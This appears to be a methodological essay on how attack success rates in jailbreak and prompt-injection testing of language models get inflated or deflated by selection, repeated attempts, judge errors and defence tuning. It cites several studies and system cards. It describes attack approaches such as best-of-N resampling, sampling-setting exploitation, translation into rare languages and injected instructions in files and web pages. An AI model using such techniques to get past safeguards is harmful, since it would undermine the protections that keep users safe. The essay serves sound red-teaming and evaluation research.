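Those figures also involve a second selection, because Marchenko and Somov scored each prompt on the group of examples where it did worst. On all three of their benchmarks, chance gains on this measure were about three times as large as on the whole test. Red-team summaries that quote the highest success rate in any category of harm also select twice, in a similar way. If the 100 goals in the running example fell into ten categories of ten, the summary would choose from 200 rates, each based on only ten attempts. If every true rate were 20% and the errors were independent, the highest rate would average about 59%.

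### Refining a strategy on the same goals

A published strategy is often the last of many versions. A red teamer tries a wording, reads the refusals, changes something and tries again, usually on the same goals. Each version that could have replaced the current one counts as another comparison, even if it doesn't appear in the report.

Suppose the team in the running example develops each of its twenty strategies over ten rounds, testing four new wordings per round on the same 100 goals, and reports the best version of each. The report lists twenty strategies, but its highest rate was selected from 800 measured versions. If every version had a true rate of 20% and independent errors, the highest measured rate would average about 33%. Versions of one strategy usually resemble each other, so the highest rate would probably be lower in practice.

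Even testing one change at a time involves selection if the team keeps only the changes that appear to help. Hu and Tang work out a case in which a change lowers the true success rate by one standard error of the measurement. If the standard error is 4 points, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement overstates the change's effect by about 6 points on average, so the team records a gain of roughly 2 points for a change that lowered the rate by 4. This happens often when most changes are harmful. In Hu and Tang's experiments, after the first rewrite of a very short instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were real improvements.

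Refinement can also give a strategy a real advantage that holds only on the test goals. A red teamer who studies the refusals may add details that suit those particular requests. The strategy would then score high again on the same goals but do worse on new ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, therefore distinguish the score of the version that happened to win from the performance expected on fresh data if the whole search were repeated. The two are the same when there is no search, but they differ once the search reuses test items.

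The largest measurements of this effect come from improving prompts for ordinary tasks, where researchers can easily score every version. In Hu and Tang's main study, language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries or solving arithmetic problems. In each of 20 rounds, the system tested four rewrites on the same small set of items and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 items the system had never used. The system's own score was 13 to 20 points too high when it used 16 items for selection, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

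The same problem occurred with a newer model and a more advanced search. When GEPA started from an already strong prompt and used 16 items to choose between versions, the reported improvements were 25 points on both question classification and banking queries, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Larger tuning sets usually leave a smaller gap. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used to tune them and 5.2 on test examples, but three of the 12 prompts that had improved on the tuning examples did worse on the test.

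A lucky measurement in one round makes that version harder to replace in the next, so the bias does not simply add up across rounds. Suppose a version with a true rate of 20% has measured 28% by luck. A new version with a true rate of 23% must now measure above 28% on the same goals to replace it. Unless the new version is also lucky, it will probably fall short, and the team will keep the weaker attack. Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. It can slow the growth of the bias, but it also leads the team to reject real improvements.

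For these reasons, the formulas are more reliable for a single choice than for a long search. Hu and Tang tested their version on the first change each system accepted in the opening round, using estimates of the true differences from an earlier pilot. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the formula predicted 9.0, although it was off by several points on individual tasks. For prompts that GEPA had refined over many rounds, the formula was too low wherever the overstatement was large, with observed figures 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA had already used the same items to decide which versions to keep in its pool, so counting only the versions in the pool missed part of the selection. Counting the strategies listed in a red-team report can likewise miss discarded versions.

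## What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Repeated attempts also raise a success rate. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a request one time in a hundred, someone who sends that request a hundred times will probably get the answer. Testing the strongest strategy again removes the luck that inflated its measured rate, but not this increase, because a persistent attacker really is more likely to get the answer.

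### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 1%, this is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63.4% for 100, and it passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

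ASR@N is the share of goals on which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. Its expected value is the average of this expression over all the goals, each with its own *p*. Knowing the average *p* is not enough to calculate it, as three imaginary systems show. A single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on each of them:

| System | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has *p* = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
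| A tenth of goals have *p* = 10%, the rest 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 1% of goals always fall, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Extra attempts make no difference for goals where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. They matter for the goals in between, especially those where each attempt has a small but real chance of success. For a given average *p*, ASR@N is highest when every goal has the same *p*. Making one of those goals easier and another equally harder always lowers ASR@N, because the easier goal would probably have been achieved anyway. Applying the formula to the average *p* therefore gives an upper bound on ASR@N for independent attempts.

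Attackers who learn from each refusal can exceed that ceiling. At the other extreme, a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same response each time it receives the same prompt, so 100 identical attempts achieve little more than one. A report that gives an ASR@N needs to describe how the attempts differed.

### A different question

ASR@1 estimates how often a single attempt works, and ASR@100 estimates what share of goals an attacker with 100 attempts would achieve. Both can be accurate for the same system. If a red team repeats a 100-attempt test on new goals from the same population, it should get about the same ASR@100. An attacker with 100 attempts also benefits from the best one, so selecting the best attempt is part of what ASR@100 is meant to measure.

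The increase from repeated attempts misleads readers only when a report omits *N* or compares results with different values of *N*. If one team makes ten attempts per goal and another makes 100, the first system in the table will appear to have a success rate of 9.6% in the first team's report and 63.4% in the second's.

ASR@N is still subject to the winner's curse when a team reports only the highest of several results. Suppose twenty strategies each have a true ASR@100 of 63.4%, and the team tests each on 100 goals. The standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty will average about 72%. About 9 points of that result are luck, on top of a real 62-point increase over a single attempt. More attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless response for a success.

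### Comparing the best of 392 responses with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study of Llama 2 13B Chat compared attacks with unequal *N*. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its new attack, Generation Exploitation, against 0.31 for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. For each goal, the researchers collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and the judge assessed only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. For GCG, they refined the prompt over 500 steps and then judged a single response.

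In effect, the study compared an ASR@392 with an ASR@1. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response on a given goal has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. If every goal were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 0.56% per response would produce a score of 0.89. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison that counts a goal as broken if any of 392 prompts from GCG's 500 steps succeeds.

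They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under every setting, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but ASR@49 rose steadily as the output became more random. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes left the average almost the same but raised ASR@49, because small chances add up over 49 attempts. The imaginary systems in the table also differ in how their successes are spread over the prompts, but here the difference arose within a single model.

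The comparison of 17 jailbreak methods discussed earlier gave each method about 50 attempts per goal but sent the unmodified request only once as a baseline, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at the very high temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%.

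Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because different judges scored the responses, although they expect the two judges to agree on most of them. Chance could also account for some of the difference, since a rate of 83% on 160 requests has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The result suggests that a single unmodified request is a poor baseline for a method that gets 50 attempts, though it does not prove that resampling is as good as the best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues want new methods to beat resampling with the same number of attempts. They also suggest a tougher baseline, in which each attempt makes a random change to the prompt.

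### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly on 159 goals takes 159,000 attempts for each combination of attack, model and judge. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that predicts ASR@1,000 from a smaller test.

Using each goal's observed share of successes as its *p* in the formula underestimates the success rate over repeated attempts, because any goal with no successes in the test gets a *p* of zero. If a goal's true *p* is 0.5%, 100 attempts will all fail 61% of the time. The formula then predicts that no attempt will ever succeed, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

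SABER estimates how *p* varies across all the goals instead of estimating each *p* separately. It assumes that the values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average *p* is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many goals are close to zero. SABER chooses the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, allowing for the chance error in each count. (Statisticians also use this combination of distributions to shrink the measured rates of strategies.)

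The next step is to work out how many goals survive *N* attempts. Those that do are mostly goals with *p* below roughly 1/*N*. Near zero, the share of a Beta distribution that lies below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*ᵅ, so the share of surviving goals should be proportional to 1/*N*ᵅ. The full calculation gives the scaling law, for large *N*:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − *C* / *N*ᵅ, where *C* = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

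Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A larger α means the surviving share shrinks faster as attempts increase. In a passage about attackers' budgets, Feng and colleagues associate a small α with rapid growth in risk, but their formulas imply the opposite.

The version that performed best in most of their tests does not need *C*. It starts from the measured success rate after *M* attempts per goal and extends it to a larger number *N*:

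ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@M) × (*M*/*N*)ᵅ

Suppose that attackers have achieved 60% of goals after 100 attempts and that α is 0.3. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies the remaining 40% by 0.1 to the power 0.3, or about 0.5. Roughly 20% of goals should then remain unachieved after 1,000 attempts, so ASR@1,000 should be about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this "anchored" formula on the 159 goals with all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. Its predictions of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per goal were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and at most 6.05, while the shortcut's were off by an average of 12.04. In the version of the paper dated February 10, 2026, the introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25 points and another passage gives 1.8, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve published results.

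The shortcut is a weak baseline. If an attack on a goal succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, the shortcut predicts that it is almost certain to succeed within 1,000. If it never succeeds in those 100, the shortcut predicts that it never will. Its prediction for ASR@1,000 is therefore practically the same as the measured ASR@100, and its 12-point error is the average rise in the success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted most of that rise, which is useful, but the comparison does not show that a Beta distribution is better than other reasonable choices.

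The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of the goals. From 200 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They stress that α and β describe one attack on one model with one judge and one set of goals, and may change if any of these changes.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write endings for harmful prompts. By 15 attempts per goal the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM gained less from repetition because its successes were concentrated on fewer goals, and this explains the reversal more than luck does. A red team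 that ranks its strategies on one attempt per goal may therefore highlight the wrong one for readers who worry about persistent attackers, however many goals it tests.

### Where the predictions fail

The Beta model assumes that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal. For any α above zero, the predicted ASR@N approaches 100% as *N* grows, which would be wrong for a system that is immune to attacks on some goals.

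In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 goals against three defended models. At least one attempt succeeded on 67 goals for Llama-3.1-8B, 22 for Qwen2.5-7B and 15 for Gemma-2-9B. Because so many goals had no successful attempts, they added a group of immune goals to the Beta model. Even then, the fitted model gave an ASR@100 of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% for the three systems, below the observed rates. They attributed the gap to a two-peaked distribution, in which nearly every attempt succeeds on some goals but attempts rarely succeed on many others. They drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts.

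Two peaks cannot explain the result for Gemma, because its 10,000 attempts included only 22 successes, spread over 15 goals, so no goal can have been broken on nearly every attempt. Chance is a more likely explanation, since a second run broke 8 goals instead of 15, and the fitted 9.3% lies between the two. On Llama, a second run broke 69 goals, so the gap between 55.3% and 67% looks like a failure of the fitted model. It is less clear how much this counts against SABER, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve differently, by the method of moments. Their anchored formula also starts from the measured ASR@100, so it cannot be wrong at that point, though it could still rise too fast or too slowly afterwards.

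Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested how fast the surviving share falls, using up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful prompts on two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. If the scaling law holds, a graph of the surviving share against *N* on logarithmic axes should settle into a straight line with a slope of −α. Instead, the line kept getting steeper, from a slope of about −0.1 at two attempts to beyond −2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli explains this with a model in which the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a normal distribution. Extremely hard prompts are then rarer than in a Beta distribution, so the surviving share falls faster and faster.

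Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 variations and compared their predictions with the longer test. The Beta model's estimates of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and almost 2 on the larger one. Biroli's model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both. SABER's own results lean the same way, with nine of its twelve predictions of ASR@1,000 too low and only two too high.

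The practical difference is sometimes small. On the smaller Qwen model, the two predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by the time they separated, fewer than one prompt in a thousand was expected to survive. Most of these experiments varied the prompts by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text. An attacker using a chatbot cannot do this, but the same pattern appeared with changes to letters. SABER's tests still reasonably support predicting the success rate at ten times as many attempts as the team has made. At a hundred times as many, the prediction depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

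At very large *N*, the result also depends on the few hardest prompts. Suppose one goal in a list of 400 has a *p* of 0.01% and all the others have at least 1%. After 1,000 attempts per goal, attacks will almost certainly have succeeded on the 399 easier goals, but there is still a 90% chance that none has succeeded on the hard one. The rest of the curve then depends only on that goal. Biroli found this effect in random subsets of the 400 prompts. Each subset followed the general trend until only its hardest prompt mattered, which happened earlier in smaller subsets. Biroli thinks the limited number of prompts may also explain why other researchers reported that the success rate eventually starts to follow a different law.

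Under stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 prompts never succeeded. The test cannot show whether they are immune or just very hard, because even after 10,000 failures in a row, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would probably succeed within 10,000 more attempts.

### Attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates for different numbers of attempts, so readers do not have to extrapolate. These rates appear in system cards, the testing reports that developers release with their models. Most concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read.

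The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an early example, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also separated the results by type of task. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200.

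Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios, based on the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues described. It gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The last column of the table shows the ceiling, which is the rate to expect if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed:

| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Ceiling |
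|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from the earlier benchmark, so only the other three rows can be compared. All the measured rates are below the ceiling, as expected if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap for Opus 5, because even if the single-attempt rate were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, the ceiling would still be 2.2%.

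The gap is hard to interpret further because the card defines its figures only as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after *k* attempts. It does not specify whether the attempts are different attacks on one scenario or repeats of the same attack, and these could give different results. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that Anthropic selected because they worked on several models, so the attempts are not a random sample of what attackers might try. According to the card, the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable because that model was part of the competition that produced the attacks.

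The number of attempts also affects how large the difference between two models appears. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on a single attempt, but ten times as vulnerable within 15 attempts. The card also reports that one attempt on Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. This comparison is fair despite the unequal values of *N*, because 14 more attempts on Sol could only widen the gap.

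The same card has a clearer set of results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan developed. Shade made 200 attempts on each scenario, and the card reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios that fell at least once. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no additional safeguards:

| Environment | Successful attempts | Scenarios that fell | Expected if all scenarios were equal |
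|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The share of successful attempts is almost the same in both environments, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, all in that one scenario. A developer would respond differently to the two results, perhaps by studying the one weak computer-use scenario but looking for a more general weakness in coding. With only 14 scenarios, though, the share that would be vulnerable in a wider population is very uncertain.

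Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Shade had practised on the same scenarios, and real attackers rarely know the exact system they are attacking or get 200 attempts unnoticed. ASR@200 is therefore a reasonable stress test, but the relevant *N* for a particular product may be much smaller.

Reporting both measures also lets readers see when they disagree. In the coding tests on Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with a safeguard that checks incoming data for injected instructions, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a report that gave only one measure could have made the safeguard look slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

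## How a search for successes collects the judge's mistakes

If a judge only rarely mistakes a harmless response for a success, its mistakes have little effect on the results when the red team makes one attempt per goal. But a team that searches for successes, by making more attempts or picking the best strategy, also finds the harmless responses that the judge counts as successes.

### Errors on a single attempt

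A judge's true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that it flags as successes. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that with one attempt per goal, these two rates determine the average measured rate:

measured rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automated panel of three judges with human labels on 600 responses. The panel flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. At those error rates, the panel would flag about 39% of a system's responses if 50% were actually harmful, and about 3% if only 1% were.

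False positives and misses cancel out at one particular true rate. This rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and miss rates, which follows from the formulas in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It is about 9% for this panel. Systems with lower true rates look more vulnerable than they are. Luck also inflates the winning strategy's rate most, in proportion, for these well-defended systems.

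### Errors over many attempts

Suppose a system never fails, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless responses. After one attempt per goal, the measured rate is 1%. After 100 attempts, the judge will have flagged at least one response on about 63% of goals, because false flags accumulate in the same way as real successes. With the panel's error rate of 2.3%, it would be 90% of goals.

This assumes that every harmless response is equally likely to fool the judge. If all the errors fall on the same 1% of goals, perhaps because the judge flags any mention of a certain topic, extra attempts add nothing. Real judges are probably somewhere in between.

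In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, one judge, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, counted successes on 100% of the requests. Another, a model that scores responses against a written rubric, counted successes on 50%. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and such text can easily contain none of the listed refusal phrases.

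A longer search does not make a response more trustworthy when the judge flags it as a success. If each attempt on a goal has a 0.1% chance of real success and the judge has a 1% false-positive rate, only about one flagged response in eleven is genuine, even if the judge never misses a success. This holds whether the first flag comes on the fifth attempt or the five-hundredth. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about models that generate programs until one passes a set of tests, where resampling cannot reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong.

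When a search covers a whole list of goals, false positives make up a growing share of the flags as it continues. The easy goals are achieved early, so later flags come mostly from goals where real successes are rare. If the judge has a 1% false-positive rate and each attempt at a goal has a 10% chance of real success, about eleven in twelve flags on that goal are genuine, but such goals soon drop out of the search.

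### Strategies that confuse the judge

The same thing happens when a team compares strategies. A strategy that produces odd responses may rank first because the judge mistakes its failures for successes more often than it does with other strategies.

Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested eight strategies on the same 50 requests and three models. One strategy translates the request into languages rare in training data and translates the response back. It ranked first with the refusal-phrase judge, at 96.0%, and last with the rubric judge, at 2.7%. They read the 50 responses selected from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, also ranked this strategy first, at 62.7%, so a majority vote among the three judges could have repeated the mistake.

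Testing on more goals reduces chance errors but not the judge's consistent errors, so it can make a wrong ranking more certain. In the running example, suppose the judge catches every real success and has a false-positive rate of 2% for nineteen of the strategies and 15% for the twentieth, whose outputs are garbled. All twenty still have a true success rate of 20%. On average, the nineteen will have a measured rate of 21.6% and the twentieth 32%. With 100 goals, the twentieth will come first about seven times in ten. With 10,000 goals, it will practically always come first, and its measured rate will settle at 32%. Fresh attempts scored by the same judge will also average 32%. Even if the garbled strategy had a true rate of only 10%, its measured rate would average 23.5%, and it would still beat the others in a large enough test.

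*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar reversal with human labels. It tested five attack methods on four models, and human labellers checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the published counts, the labellers judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped.) On the smallest model, best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per goal, had the highest measured success rate. It ranked last once each method's rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged responses that the labellers judged harmful.

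That correction is rough and may be too harsh on best-of-N. A long search can yield several flagged responses for one goal, and only one has to be genuine for the attack to succeed. If each flagged response independently has a 20% chance of being genuine, five of them give a 67% chance of at least one real success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

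### Eight judges on the same responses

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on earlier work or on whatever standard a judge model applied.

They then took eight judges from those papers and ran them on identical outputs. They used 520 harmful requests, two models and two attacks, with one response for each combination, or 2,080 in all. One attack was GCG. The other alters the model itself to suppress refusals. The first author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand and counted 48 successes. The table shows the share of goals that each judge counted as broken by GCG, and its disagreements with the human labels:

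| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
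| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The measured rates run from 1.9% to 7.7%, a fourfold range. The judges all saw the same responses, so sampling luck cannot explain the differences between them. The rate also depends on the scoring threshold. When Wan and colleagues counted only scores of 5 on the 1-to-5 scale, instead of 3 or more, that judge's overall rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3%.

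The choice of judge also changed which model appeared more robust. Llama 3 appeared much more robust under the HarmBench classifier, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama 2 appeared more robust under OpenAI Moderation, and that difference was significant. The two models were about equally robust according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier had missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly ones that produced fake news and other misinformation. OpenAI Moderation had flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

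A judge can also get the total nearly right while flagging mostly the wrong responses. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 responses, not far from the human count of 48, but only 13 responses were in both sets.

The large gap between the two attacks remained under all eight judges, with the attack that alters the model scoring at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG. The experiment covers only two attacks, two older open-weight models and one English dataset, and four of the eight judges use the same model, GPT-4o. One person supplied the human labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than the truth. Some of the "errors" in the table reflect different definitions of harm, such as whether an obviously absurd news story counts as misinformation.

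The experiment also used one response per goal, so it does not measure what a search would do, but its false alarms allow a rough estimate. False alarms made up between 0.6% and 4.5% of the responses that the human labelled harmless. Even at 0.6%, if the errors were independent, the judge would mark about 45% of goals as broken after seeing 100 harmless responses to each.

### Adding a second judge

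One remedy is to count a success only if a second judge agrees. If two judges each have a 1% false-positive rate and err independently, both will flag the same harmless response once in 10,000 times. With 100 attempts per goal on a system that never fails, adding the second judge lowers the share of goals falsely counted as successes from 63% to 1%. But if the second judge repeats half of the first one's errors, the share falls only to 39%.

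Judge models tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The effective number of independent judges is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of prompt does not eliminate the shared errors. Neither result comes from judging harmful responses, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports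 the same pattern there. Four judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of responses that another judge had already flagged. This is harder than judging ordinary outputs, but a second judge faces the same task when checking what the first one flagged.

Choosing a better judge can help more than adding judges. On another of Kohli's datasets, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the majority vote of all nine. Requiring judges to agree also misses more real successes.

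A team can instead use one model to pick the most promising response to each request and another, the judge, to decide whether it succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this with 49 responses per request on Llama 2 and found "only a modest reduction" in the success rate compared with having the judge assess every response. The judge may have made few mistakes. But the model that picked the responses was trained in the same way as the judge, on different data from the same source, so it may instead have tended to pick responses that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

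### Human review of the winning cases

People can check the apparent successes, which are usually few enough to read. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), the red teamer, a second person and then a GPT-4o classifier all had to confirm a success. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), human graders found that the judge's false-positive rate was 1% for GPT-4o but 43% for a model with a defence called circuit breaking, which tends to make a model answer harmful requests with incoherent text.

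If the team reviews only the winner's successes, the comparison becomes unfair to the winner. In the example with the garbled strategy, review would cut that strategy's rate from 32% to 20%, below the uncorrected 21.6% of the other nineteen. The team therefore has to apply the same review to every strategy it wants to compare. It also needs to check a sample of the responses the judge marked as failures, because reading only the flagged responses cannot recover successes that the judge missed.

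Reviewers make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. If reviewers check only a sample and find no mistakes by the judge, that result is weaker evidence when the judge's verdicts guided the attack. *REPRO* (2026) describes such a search and acknowledges that, although its later check found no false positives, the check cannot put an upper limit on their share.

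### Error rates for each strategy and system

With enough human labels, a team can estimate the judge's error rates and reverse the single-attempt formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the garbled strategy, this gives (32% − 15%) / (100% − 15%), which is the correct 20%. If the team used the average false-positive rate of all twenty strategies, 2.65%, it would get about 30%. The team therefore needs separate labels for each strategy and each system. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the panel's false-positive rate is 2.3% overall, but 7.6% for chemical threats and 4.6% for the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. A summary meant to highlight the most vulnerable category could instead highlight the one where the judge errs most.

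*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of judge error rates for two systems can reverse their ranking. On a set of biology questions, one model's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than the other's. With shared error rates, the corrected estimate put that model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction formula divided by a number close to zero.

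Estimating how many false successes a long search will produce requires far more labels. Suppose people label 100 harmless responses and find that the judge wrongly flagged one. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Over 100 independent attempts per goal, a rate at the low end would produce false successes on about 2.5% of goals, and a rate at the high end would produce them on more than 99%. Labeling a sample of the goals that the search marked as broken is more practical, and it tests the judge and the search together.

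The labels should also come from the search itself. *Depth, Not Breadth* relied on repeated attempts, but its human labels covered only single attempts on other models. The paper describes a human audit of the repeated attempts as the right way to close this gap, but does not include one.

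## How selection can make a system look safer than it is

When a developer tests several versions of a defence and reports the lowest attack success rate, that rate tends to be too low because it partly reflects luck, as does the highest rate reported by a red team. A rate can also be too low because the same scorer both chose and graded the system's answers, or because the red team used only weak attacks. Testing on more goals does not fix either of these last two errors.

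### The lowest of ten rates

Suppose a developer tries one attack strategy on ten versions of a defence, using the same 100 goals, and the strategy's true success rate is 20% against every version. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the lowest of ten independent rates averages 1.54 standard errors below the true value. A developer who reports only the lowest rate will therefore report about 14% on average. If the true rate against the undefended system is also 20%, the defence has not reduced the success rate at all, but it will seem to stop about three in ten of the attacks that used to succeed.

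Versions of one defence usually run on the same model and fail on many of the same goals, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the lowest measured rate averages 15.6%. Real differences between the versions also reduce the bias. Suppose the true rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The formula that Hu and Tang derived for rewritten prompts, with its sign reversed, then gives an average of about 10% for the lowest measured rate and 14% for that version's true rate. On average, the developer picks a version that is better than most of the ten but reports a rate about 4 points too low.

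When attacks already rarely succeed, choosing the best-scoring of several versions can produce a perfect score, with no successful attacks. If ten versions each have a true attack success rate of 3%, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will show no successes in 100 independent attempts. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is 99%.

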